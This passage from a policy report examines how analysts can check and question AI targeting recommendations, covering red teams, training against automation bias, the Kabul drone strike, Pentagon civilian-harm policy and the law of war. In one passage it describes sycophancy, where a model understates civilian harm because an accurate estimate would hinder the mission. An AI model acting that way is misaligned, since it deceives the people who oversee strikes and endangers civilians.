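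A cap on files also delays genuine targets. It makes the order of the queue matter more, because analysts may never reach a low-ranked file, and the software that produces the outputs usually ranks them too. A command can evade the cap by putting 30 buildings into one file or by writing a shorter check into the rules. A minimum time per file would not stop this, since an analyst can leave a window open and look at something else. Planting errors in the files would show whether checks had become worse while the cap stayed the same on paper.

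### Does friction cost lives?

All these designs slow people down, and sometimes the human check is itself dangerous. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. More generally, she writes that putting a person in front of a machine can add to the load on people under stress.

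The catapult launch example supports leaving narrow tasks with a known right answer to the machine. But deciding whether a compound stores rockets is an open question about a place that may be new to the software. The objection is much stronger for crews facing incoming missiles.

Friction can also make people reject good advice, and the meals experiment gives some idea of how often. Forced reflection raised accuracy from 8 to 27 per cent when the AI was wrong, yet hardly changed it overall. Since the AI was right about three-quarters of the time, accuracy on those meals must have fallen from roughly 72 to 67 per cent. (This is a back-calculation from averages, and the fall could be chance.)

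| Per 1,000 decisions | AI wrong in 25% | AI wrong in 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra right answers when the AI is wrong | 48 | 10 |
| Right answers lost when the AI is right | 38 | 48 |

With a fairly accurate system, then, the same friction would lose about five correct answers for each error it caught. It would still be worthwhile if a wrongful strike did more than five times as much harm as wrongly rejecting a genuine target. That seems likely for a fixed building that the force can strike tomorrow, but it may not be true for a launcher about to fire.

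### Should the check depend on the time available and the harm?

Designers can apply friction selectively. *Adjust for Trust* tested a forced ten-second pause that appeared only when a user's trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10. The pause improved both reliance and accuracy. An "AI is thinking" message shown for ten seconds when trust was low did not help. But the experiment varied friction with trust, not with urgency or harm.

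A simple calculation can test the idea for those two. It assumes that 5 per cent of nominations are wrong, that a longer check catches half of the errors, and that a genuine target that escapes kills three people. These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out the deaths of fighters.

| Target | Civilian deaths if the nomination is wrong | Chance that a genuine target escapes during the check | Expected deaths the check prevents | Expected deaths the delay causes |
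| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launcher in open desert | 2 | 40% | 0.05 | 1.14 |
| Launcher beside a block of flats | 50 | 40% | 1.25 | 1.14 |
| Walled compound | 50 | 1% | 1.25 | 0.03 |

The longer check is clearly wrong for the launcher in the desert and clearly right for the compound. The launcher beside the flats is a close call, although it is as urgent as the one in the desert. So the reply is sound if the system considers time and harm together, since a single "urgent" button would treat both launchers alike.

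The table doesn't show that the harm estimate depends on the building being labelled correctly. Staff who believed that the Minab school was a naval building would have estimated few civilian deaths, and the file would have gone to the short check. The system should require staff to estimate how many people could die *if the label is wrong*. Any building large enough to hold a hundred people would then get the longer check, whatever its label in the database.

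### How a commander could misuse "urgent"

When urgent files move faster, people have a reason to label files urgent. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish time that is inherently scarce from time that commanders have made scarce. A nuclear missile usually arrives less than 30 minutes after launch, and no order can change that. In Gaza, according to their reading of the press reports, time was short because superiors pressed staff to keep pace with the software.

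A commander could schedule a strike on a warehouse for tonight and then mark it urgent because little time remains. A unit behind on its daily count could mark files urgent to get more of them through. A headquarters could declare the whole campaign urgent in its first hour and never withdraw the order. They could all do this in good faith, since a self-imposed deadline feels as pressing as any other to the people who have to meet it.

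The software can make the marking harder to misuse. It can accept only reasons that concern the target or troops in danger, such as a launcher preparing to move or a platoon under fire, and reject "scheduled strike time". It can also record who set the deadline and make the marking expire, so that a target still in place two hours later goes back to the full check.

Auditors could then count how many targets staff marked as urgent. Roughly 30 per cent of the targets in the campaign against Iran were dynamic, so if staff in a similar campaign marked 80 per cent as urgent, they would need to explain why. A better test is to check the urgent targets that no aircraft could reach in time. If staff said that 40 of these would leave within the hour, and sensors found 30 of them in the same place the next day, most of them were not urgent.

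## Which training and command practices make people willing to object?

An analyst whose screen has a hold control may still decide not to use it. Patricia Brennan, writing for The Washington Institute in November 2026, argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. A course might teach them that, but whether they then speak up depends more on what happened to the last person who objected.

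### Letting operators see the machine fail

Trainers can teach people that automation can be wrong by making it fail during training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 on 24 people who supervised a simulated life-support system with the help of an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, some participants saw the aid make a few wrong diagnoses, while the researchers only warned the others that it could be wrong. The researchers then recorded how much information each person checked before accepting the aid's advice, and whether they followed a false recommendation.

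Participants who had seen failures in training checked significantly more, but some still checked too little. Those who followed false advice tended to check least. The experiment was too small to show whether the training prevents errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. For example, if four of 12 untrained people and one of 12 trained people made such errors (invented numbers), a gap that large would arise by chance about a third of the time.

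In a companion experiment, the aid failed during training by staying silent when a fault occurred. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, report that people who experienced these misses relied less on the alarm and made fewer errors of omission. The misses did not affect how well people checked the aid's diagnoses or how many errors of commission they made. This study also had only 24 participants.

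People may learn to watch only for the kind of failure they have seen. An analyst trained on files where the software missed a school could get better at looking for omissions and still accept a false "rocket store" label. A course would need to include both omissions and false labels.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review that Manzey co-wrote, is more pessimistic, concluding that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. This is compatible with the experiments if training reduces the bias without eliminating it. It is unclear how long the benefit would last in a job where the machine is right for weeks at a time.

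Some military training now covers cognitive bias, including automation bias. US Joint Special Operations Command developed its own course on cognitive bias and ordered units to include it in mission rehearsals and pre-deployment preparation, according to the DoD Inspector General (2026). A learning page from the Royal Australian Air Force uses Operation Epic Fury to teach students about automation bias, human oversight and testing. Commanders need such training too. The foreword to Pfaff (2026), a US Army monograph, says the central challenge is determining when commanders should trust machine-supported conclusions.

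No published evaluation from 2025 or 2026 seems to show whether any military AI course helps people catch wrong outputs. The West Point cadets' low error rate doesn't show whether training helps, because the cadets differed from the public in too many other ways. A force could test a course by planting errors in analysts' files before it, just after it and six months later, and comparing the results with those of units still waiting for the training.

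### How airlines taught junior crew to challenge a captain

In December 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The first officer and the flight engineer mentioned the falling fuel level but did not get him to land in time. The engines stopped, and ten people died in the crash. US investigators recommended that airlines train captains to involve their crews and train junior members to be assertive. NASA held a workshop on such accidents in 1979, and United introduced a training programme in 1981. This kind of training became known as crew resource management.

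It lets junior members press an objection more firmly, one step at a time. A widely taught version has four steps, shown here with invented wording.

| Step | In the cockpit | In a targeting cell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe | "How much fuel will we have when we land?" | "When did we take this picture?" |
| Alert | "At this rate we'll run out in ten minutes." | "The film shows men unloading pipe, so the label may be wrong." |
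| Challenge | "Captain, we need to turn for the runway now." | "I recommend we hold this target until another drone pass. Do you agree?" |
| Emergency | The first officer takes the controls | The analyst places a hold |

The steps help because the captain has learned them too, and so can recognise the third step as a procedure when it might otherwise sound like insubordination. Crews also learn to state the problem and a solution, because a question like "Are you happy with the fuel?" is easy to brush aside.

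Evaluations provide more evidence that the training changes behaviour than that it prevents accidents. In 2001, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of the training and found that participants generally liked it, learned from it and changed their behaviour as intended. The reviewers could not establish whether it had made flying safer.

Accidents are so rare that it is very hard to test whether the training prevents them. If one flight in a million ended in a fatal accident and the training prevented a fifth of those accidents, researchers would need about 350 million flights in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Accident rates have fallen since the 1970s, but aircraft, warning systems and air traffic control improved over the same period.

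### What a targeting cell could borrow from the cockpit

A targeting cell could adopt the four steps almost unchanged, along with the captain's preflight request that the crew speak up. At the start of each shift, a commander could name one kind of error to look for and the officer who will respond to holds.

Other parts of crew resource management don't transfer so easily. A captain who ignores a good warning may die in the crash, but a commander who ignores one is usually far from the strike. Pilots sit side by side, while an analyst may work in another country and know the commander only through a supervisor. A junior pilot can also take the controls as a last resort, but an analyst can't intervene in a similar way unless the software and the rules allow them to place a hold.

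Assertiveness can also spread a mistake. The petty officer on the *Vincennes* repeatedly interrupted his superiors to report that the airliner was descending, and he was wrong. Training in crew resource management might have made him even more persistent. No one answered him by reading out the altitude. A targeting cell should therefore teach people to point to the evidence when they challenge a judgment and to check it when someone else does.

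Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers so that others can learn from errors that harm nobody. NASA is separate from the regulator that can punish the people who report. A targeting command could similarly keep reports of caught errors away from the officers who write performance reviews. This would be harder than in aviation, because few people work on each file and a supervisor could often guess who wrote a report.

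### The Kabul drone strike of 29 August 2021

On 29 August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The target was Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and CIVIC, a group that campaigns to protect civilians in war, lists three of his children and a cousin among the dead. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) classes the strike as an AI-assisted misidentification. The official findings made public do not support this, and attribute the strike to the way people interpreted intelligence and communicated.

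US forces were evacuating Kabul airport, where a suicide bomber had struck days earlier. General Frank McKenzie, then head of Central Command, said that leaders at the airport and in the strike cell received more than 60 pieces of intelligence in the 36 hours before the strike. Roque's *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* reports that the strike cell was based in Qatar and had orders to disrupt attacks on the evacuation. Intelligence indicated that attackers would use a Toyota Corolla. The cell followed Ahmadi's white Corolla for eight hours, during which confirmation bias led officials to see his activity as threatening, according to CBS News.

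A long period of watching can make a weak suspicion seem strong. Suppose analysts begin with odds of 1 to 20 that a driver is a bomber, and then six times see him do something ordinary, such as carrying a container to his car. An aid worker is just as likely to do these things, so the odds should stay at 1 to 20. But if the analysts treat each sighting as twice as likely for a bomber, the odds rise to 64 to 20, or a probability of 76 per cent. (The numbers are invented.)

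The next day, in a briefing that CNN (2021) carried live, Major General Hank Taylor called the car an imminent threat and cited significant secondary explosions. The Pentagon admitted its mistake in September.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the strike. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that his team interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved, and that he blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". He found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence by any individual. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him describing an "aggregate process breakdown".

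Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports that evidence of a child was visible two minutes before the strike. Said pointed out that he had weeks to study the data, while the strike cell had hours.

Said recommended adding a red team, people whose job is to argue against an assessment, to strike cells that make such quick decisions. Air Force Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* quotes his example of an objection they might raise, that an activity which looks threatening "could also be very benign". In the invented case above, the red team would ask how often an aid worker would do the same thing. Said also recommended better information sharing between the cell and those supporting it, and a review of how cells check for civilians before a strike.

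These measures might not have saved Ahmadi. According to The Truth International, Said found that better communication could have raised more doubts but might not have prevented the strike. A red team would have had the same reports of an imminent attack, but it would have had eight hours to question the interpretation, far longer than the crew of the *Vincennes* had. The Intercept (2021) criticises the evidence that can justify such strikes as often "razor thin". If so little evidence is required, a strike can go ahead even when a red team wins the argument about what the evidence shows.

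### From a red team in Kabul to a plan for the whole Pentagon

According to Just Security, press reports on botched air strikes in Afghanistan and Syria and demands from civil society led the Pentagon to publish its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan on 25 August 2022. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, which the department was supposed to finish by the end of September 2025.

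One of the plan's objectives was to reduce mistaken identification and cognitive bias. It called for red teams to work continuously, and sometimes as a set step in the targeting cycle, whereas Said had wanted them in fast-moving strike cells. The Army reopened its red-team school and held the first course from 28 August to 6 October 2023. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence taught a foundation course and provided expertise to commands.

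The DoD Inspector General found real progress by February 2025. The main text of the May 2026 review counts seven objectives as mostly complete and four as partly complete, but its appendix counts six and five. The appendix lists the objective on misidentification and bias as partly complete.

Part of the reason was a dispute over what counts as certain. The plan required the Joint Staff to standardise the words for levels of certainty. The Joint Staff added common terms to its doctrine but did not set the level of confidence officers need for positive identification. The inspector general thought this might not meet the plan's intent, but the Joint Staff replied that the plan had never called for such a threshold. An analyst who writes "moderate confidence" in an objection therefore still has no shared rule for judging whether that is enough.

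No one knows how many errors the plan's steps caught. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended that the department set goals for the plan's effects and ways to measure them, but the department did not agree. The inspector general mostly checked whether offices had written policies, hired people and held courses.

### How the plan lost its staff

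In February 2025 the acting policy chief at the Pentagon and the Secretary of the Army each proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the centre. In May the department asked Congress to repeal the law that requires it. By April 2026 Hegseth had not formally announced a decision, but much of the programme had already stopped:

- The steering committee had not met since December 2024.
- One combatant command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025.
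- The Army stopped funding red-team instructors and a database for reports of civilian harm.
- The centre lost many of its staff and leaders. It had once employed 40 civilians and had trained 212 people from commands and other agencies, The Intercept (2026) reported in July.

The inspector general found that the department had not fully met any objective by the deadline and might not comply with its own policy, which federal law requires. Hiring delays and weak oversight had slowed the plan before 2025, so the cuts do not explain every failure.

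The Pentagon disputes part of this. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied that the centre still had full-time staff, that the department was complying with the law, and that its policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities. The Joint Staff said the Army's red-team training ended because of funding constraints and that it was exploring an alternative with the University at Albany. The inspector general considered the replies inadequate and left both recommendations unresolved. A former head of harm assessments at the centre called the review a "whitewash", according to The Intercept (2026).

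Soon after taking office, Hegseth asked top commanders about cutting the civilian-protection programme, and they advised against it, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). The article adds that the programme could be partly restored. Officials on the Joint Staff and in the combatant commands also gave the inspector general military reasons for keeping it. They said that a strike on the wrong target wastes munitions, takes staff away from their usual work and can damage alliances.

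The missing civilian-harm review before the Minab strike is the clearest reported link between the cuts and a particular disaster, but it remains unclear whether the reviewers would have questioned the site. The plan's decline shows how easily leaders can remove people whose main job is to raise doubts, without having to forbid objections.

### What a commander can do

A commander who wants objections can start with a red team that does not depend on the strike cell for its evidence or its promotions. Five people on 12-hour shifts who spend 40 minutes on each file can examine only 90 files a day, so in a campaign of 1,000 targets a day they have to choose. They might take 60 files in which a mistake could kill many people and pick another 30 at random, because an old label like the one at Minab does not look doubtful.

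**Protected dissent** means an analyst can object without being punished and can bypass a supervisor who refuses to pass the objection on. The inspector general's office protects employees who disclose possible fraud, waste and abuse, but a doubt about a walled compound does not obviously fit that description. Formal complaints are also slow. The inspector general took more than a year to investigate the complaints at Central Command, while a strike may happen within hours. Analysts would benefit more from a round-the-clock duty officer outside the strike cell who can reach the commander.

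Formal protection for people who object works only if analysts believe in it. Commanders can make it credible by thanking objectors in front of their colleagues, especially when an objection was well reasoned but turned out to be wrong.

**Recording objections** and checking later who was right also helps. Correct objections usually leave no proof, so a command would have to look for it, for example by using spare drone time to revisit a random sample of the targets it dropped after objections. Mackiewicz proposes after-action reports on where AI choices worked or failed, and independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. The boards would miss false nominations that analysts stopped unless the command counted those as failures too.

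Commanders who want to reward justified holds will misjudge them if they look only at the result. Suppose 50 files in 1,000 are wrong. A good red team objects to 60 per cent of the wrong files and 10 per cent of the correct ones, which makes 30 correct objections and 95 mistaken ones. The team catches most of the errors, although about three-quarters of its objections are mistaken. A commander who praised only the 30 correct objections would teach the team to object less. It is better to judge an objection by whether it was reasonable on the evidence available at the time.

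The most direct preparation is an exercise in which the machine is wrong and the commander is impatient. The staff work through a queue of files while an officer playing the commander asks every ten minutes why the list is late. One file contains a school that still has an old military label. The exercise staff record who notices, how long the doubt takes to reach the commander and how much its wording has softened by then. The machine should be right in other rounds, or analysts will learn that they can pass by objecting. Real commanders should take part, because they need to practise answering objections to strikes they want.

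US forces began adding civilian-harm considerations to exercises in 2024, including PANAMAX and KEEN EDGE. It is not publicly known whether any of these exercises included a wrong machine output. There is also no direct evidence that any of these five measures reduces wrongful strikes. The case for them comes from aviation, laboratory work on automation and inquiries into past mistakes.

### Does routine red teaming become a formality?

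Critics of red teams argue that if every strike must be challenged, the challenge will become a routine in which the appointed sceptic asks the usual questions and the planners give the usual answers before carrying on. Some experimental evidence supports this worry. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that a group member who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than one whom the researchers had told to play devil's advocate. A ritual challenge can even do harm if the analyst and the commander both become less careful because they rely on the red team's review.

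The objection holds for red teams that commanders judge by activity. In the example above, the good team made 125 objections and caught 30 of the 50 errors. A team that picked 125 files at random would look just as busy but catch only about six. Commanders can distinguish the two teams by planting errors and counting how many each team catches, but not by counting meetings or objections.

Several arrangements make red-team review less likely to become a ritual. The team can choose which files to challenge, so that planners don't know in advance which ones it will pick. It can use evidence the planners have not seen, such as a new satellite image. Its members can rotate back into ordinary analysis before they become known for always objecting. If the team asks for a hold, rules can require the commander to answer its specific doubt in writing, which is harder to do by habit than ticking a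 box marked "red team consulted".

When a strike cannot wait, a full red-team review will be too slow or too shallow to matter. A platoon under fire is better served by one person in the cell whose job is to ask what else the target could be. When the target is a building and the strike can wait, the command has time to review the target and also to test the red team by planting errors for it to find. If the team misses most of them for three months and never changes a decision, the commander should replace it or return its members to ordinary review.

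## What do law and policy require of human review?

The duty to check a target comes from the law of war, so it remains even if a commander disbands a red team. The fullest statement of that duty is in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The first three duties in this table come from that treaty.

| Duty | Source | What an analyst with a doubt can get from it |
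| --- | --- | --- |
| Do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful | Article 57(2)(a)(i) | A reason to ask for time and evidence, but no fixed amount of either |
| In case of doubt, treat a person as a civilian, and presume that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use | Articles 50(1) and 52(3) | A default of holding fire |
| Cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that civilian harm would be excessive | Article 57(2)(b) | The strongest argument for a late hold, if the analyst can reach someone able to stop the strike |
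| Refuse a manifestly unlawful order | Customary and national military law | Legal cover for refusing, in extreme cases |

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not. Customary law, the rules that states follow because they consider them legally binding, still applies to all three. The International Committee of the Red Cross concluded in a 2005 study that the duties to verify and to cancel are part of customary law, and the United States and Israel both accept that an attacker must take feasible precautions.

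The rule on doubt is more contested. For years the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* said that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. A 2023 revision tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. Britain, which has joined the Protocol, declared that the presumption applies only when substantial doubt remains after an assessment, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect troops.

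None of these texts gives a percentage for how much doubt rules out an attack. If any doubt did, a force could hardly attack anything, so the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked in its 2003 *Galić* judgment whether it was reasonable to believe that the person was a fighter. A reviewer who knows that one Lavender nomination in ten is wrong could argue either way about whether a man with no other evidence against him meets that test.

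The presumption of civilian use in Article 52(3) also applies only when someone has a doubt. The article names schools, but the file on the Minab school described a naval facility, so a reviewer who believed it would have had no reason to apply the presumption. The duty to verify is broader because it applies even when everyone is certain.

### What does "feasible" mean?

Britain's declaration defines a feasible precaution as one that is practicable or practically possible, considering all the circumstances at the time, humanitarian and military. The United States has joined a treaty on incendiary weapons that uses almost the same definition. The Pentagon's manual lists factors to weigh, including the effect on the mission, the risk to the force's own troops, the likely benefit to civilians, and the time, resources or money required.

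Suppose an analyst wants a new satellite image that will take six hours to arrive. If the target is a launcher about to fire from open desert, waiting would defeat the purpose of the attack and probably protect nobody, so the check is not feasible. If the target is a walled compound that will still be there tomorrow, a six-hour delay would matter little and the image might show children, so the check is probably feasible. Searching online for the compound's address takes five minutes and is feasible for almost any fixed target.

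What is practicable also depends on a force's equipment. Software that can compare old and new images in seconds makes it harder to claim that the comparison was impracticable. After the Minab strike, Palantir reportedly added a function to Maven that flags inconsistent intelligence. A command that now leaves such a function switched off would find it harder to justify missing an inconsistency than one that never had it.

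Lawyers judge a decision to attack on what the attacker knew or could reasonably have found out at the time. But part of the duty to verify targets arises well before any particular strike. In 2000, a committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor called the duty high but not absolute, and wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on targets.

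The same committee examined NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which planners had mistaken for a Yugoslav military supply agency. According to the account US officials gave China, an intelligence officer had questioned the target before the strike. The duty to verify targets gave him no way to stop it. The committee recommended no criminal investigation, reasoning that others had given the aircrew and senior leaders wrong information.

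### Can a commander who chose the pace cite lack of time?

Under one legal view, speed can justify a shorter review, within limits. The definition of "feasible" includes military considerations, and speed can be one of them. A commander could argue that the first day's assault on Iran had to hit about 1,000 targets before crews dispersed their launchers, and that only short checks were practicable within that plan. The Pentagon's manual supports part of this argument because it counts time as a burden.

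On the opposing view, the duty also covers the choice of pace. Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which includes the people who set the timetable. If they could cite a lack of time that they had created, they could reduce their own legal duty as far as they liked.

Dorsey and Bo (2025) give this second view some support in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*. They reject the assumption that these tools are harmless because they only assist people, and argue that speed, system error and cognitive bias can distort oversight. They assess the tools against the duty to take precautions, which makes speed a legal question. Their case study of Israel's reported use of such systems in Gaza depends on accounts that Israel disputes.

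The second view is more convincing for targets that can wait. A commander who schedules a strike for tonight has to justify the schedule, unlike one facing an enemy who is about to fire and has therefore created the urgency. In the earlier invented case, 20 reviewers could properly check 480 of the first day's 1,000 targets, so the commander would have to explain why the other 520 could not wait about a day. That is easy to explain for a launcher and much harder for a building with an old label.

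No court seems to have settled this for AI-assisted targeting. The nearest official finding is the UN fact-finding mission's conclusion that the United States failed to do everything feasible at Minab, but it is not a court judgment. Even the stricter view mostly helps people who judge a strike afterwards. An analyst on shift can cite Article 57 to a military lawyer but cannot use it to get more reviewers.

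### When can an analyst refuse?

The duty to refuse covers orders that are obviously illegal. Israeli courts have described such an order as having a black flag flying over it. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, which neither Israel nor the United States has joined, the defence of following orders also fails if the order was manifestly unlawful. US military law presumes that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime.

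An order to bomb a building that everyone knows is a working school would meet this test, but an order to finish 24 files by midnight would not, even if the hurry led to an illegal strike. An analyst who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a compound is civilian also has weak grounds for refusing, because the colonel may have better intelligence. An analyst who refuses may be punished if a court-martial finds that the order was lawful. Analysts with ordinary doubts need a procedure for holding the strike, which the duty to refuse does not provide.

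### What Directive 3000.09 covers

Policy can require more than the law does. The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The Congressional Research Service (2026) says this does not require manual control or a human in the loop. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguous wording of 2012. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that the phrase still has no agreed definition. US diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level of judgement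 varies with the situation. That is a fair reason not to set a fixed review time, but it leaves analysts with no minimum to cite.

Allies use similarly broad terms. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes more concrete parts of the directive, such as rules on training and on testing in realistic conditions, and a requirement that trained operators can readily understand the weapon's interface. These rules would give an analyst better information if they applied to targeting software.

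Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. The directive's definitions complicate this reading a little, because a semi-autonomous weapon can include functions that find possible targets and point them out to an operator. The directive may therefore cover a drone that marks a truck on its pilot's screen, but apparently not headquarters software that marks the same truck.

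The Minab strike shows why the gap matters. People reportedly chose the coordinates and decided to launch the missiles, and nothing suggests the missiles selected their own target. A reviewer applying the directive to the missiles could find enough human judgement without ever examining the database or the software that supplied the recommendation.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also describe faults that ordinary weapons testing might miss. One is sycophancy, in which an AI model gives users the answer they seem to want. For example, a model could underestimate civilian harm when an accurate estimate would hinder the mission. Command pressure would then affect the estimate before an analyst saw it. Researchers have observed such faults in experiments, but the memo gives no case of sycophancy in a real targeting system.

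### The 2026 rewrite

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the revision by early December.

The memorandum's main aim is faster adoption of AI, but some of its requirements could help reviewers. It requires AI systems across the national security agencies, including decision-support systems, to be reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, but doesn't specify who must have that ability. A hold control for analysts would fit the definition, but so would an off switch that only a senior officer could use. The memorandum also orders a training curriculum on what AI systems can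 and cannot do.

Its accountability section holds commanders accountable for meeting obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' privacy. The section does not mention checking targets, although the introduction promises precise operations that minimise harm to civilians.

Trump also rescinded the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25 and its guidance, which had barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. This was one of the few US rules governing the estimates that casualty thresholds depend on. NSPM-11 orders a new governance policy and a classified annex, so there may be a replacement that the public cannot see.

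Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if it shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement.

Others want the revision to cover more. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole AI-enabled sequence from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would add four rules for decision support, which differ in how much they would help an analyst:

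- **A named person accountable for each engagement.** This could make that person more careful, but it gives an analyst no extra time and no power to stop a strike.
- **Careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle.** This promises time but doesn't say where the reviewers will come from. If the invented team of 20 had to review each of 1,000 targets at four stages in one day, each review would last 3.6 minutes.
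- **Readable records of the system's reasoning, with logs.** These give an analyst information, provided the record reflects how the system actually reached its answer.
- **Legal review of the software as a "means or method of warfare".** Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons, means and methods. A review could require a hold control before a command adopts the software, but it would take place long before any analyst had a doubt about a particular file.

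Suppliers have little room to impose stricter conditions. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon now requires vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The Pentagon took what the magazine calls coercive actions against Anthropic after the company rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. NSPM-11 also directs agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of a system that troops depend on. Most binding limits on the US military's use of these models therefore have to come from the law and the military's own policy.

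### The Political Declaration and the UN talks

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It is broader than Directive 3000.09 because it explicitly includes decision-support systems. Under one clause, states should train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias.

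The declaration is not legally binding, and its training clause addresses only part of the problem. Training may help an analyst notice a wrong label, but the analyst still needs time to check it and a way to stop the strike. A state could meet the clause by running an annual course, even if its analysts spend only 20 seconds reviewing each file.

The UN talks cover only autonomous weapons. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. A 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over such weapons. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

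The conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November with a two-year mandate to develop the instrument and recommend its legal form, but not to negotiate a treaty. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross committee regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations at the UN General Assembly a month earlier.

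Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries at the conference supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Decisions require consensus, so any single state can block them.

Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might do little to help analysts question machine outputs, because software that proposes 1,000 targets a day does not count as an autonomous weapon if a person approves each one, however briefly. Such a treaty could even encourage some governments to keep a nominal approver, because one click would exempt the system from the ban. To prevent this, negotiators would have to define human intervention, including what evidence the person must see and what power they must have to refuse.

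### What Congress has asked for

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission is a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives that can draw attention to a problem but cannot write law. It took up decision support at a hearing on 16 September 2026. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

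The House Democrats who wrote to Hegseth in March about civilian casualties also asked whether people review AI's work in the Iran campaign "and at what point", according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*. The timing matters because a review before the software updates its list could miss whatever the update adds. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers wrote in September that the Pentagon had put adoption ahead of governance, possibly leading to faulty AI-assisted operations.

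Congress has legislated mostly on reporting and testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes two provisions. Section 251 of the defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09 and explain its reasons. Section 1066 of the act for 2025 requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that section 1533 of the act for 2026 provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. This could give analysts better information about a system's error rate if the team shares its results with them.

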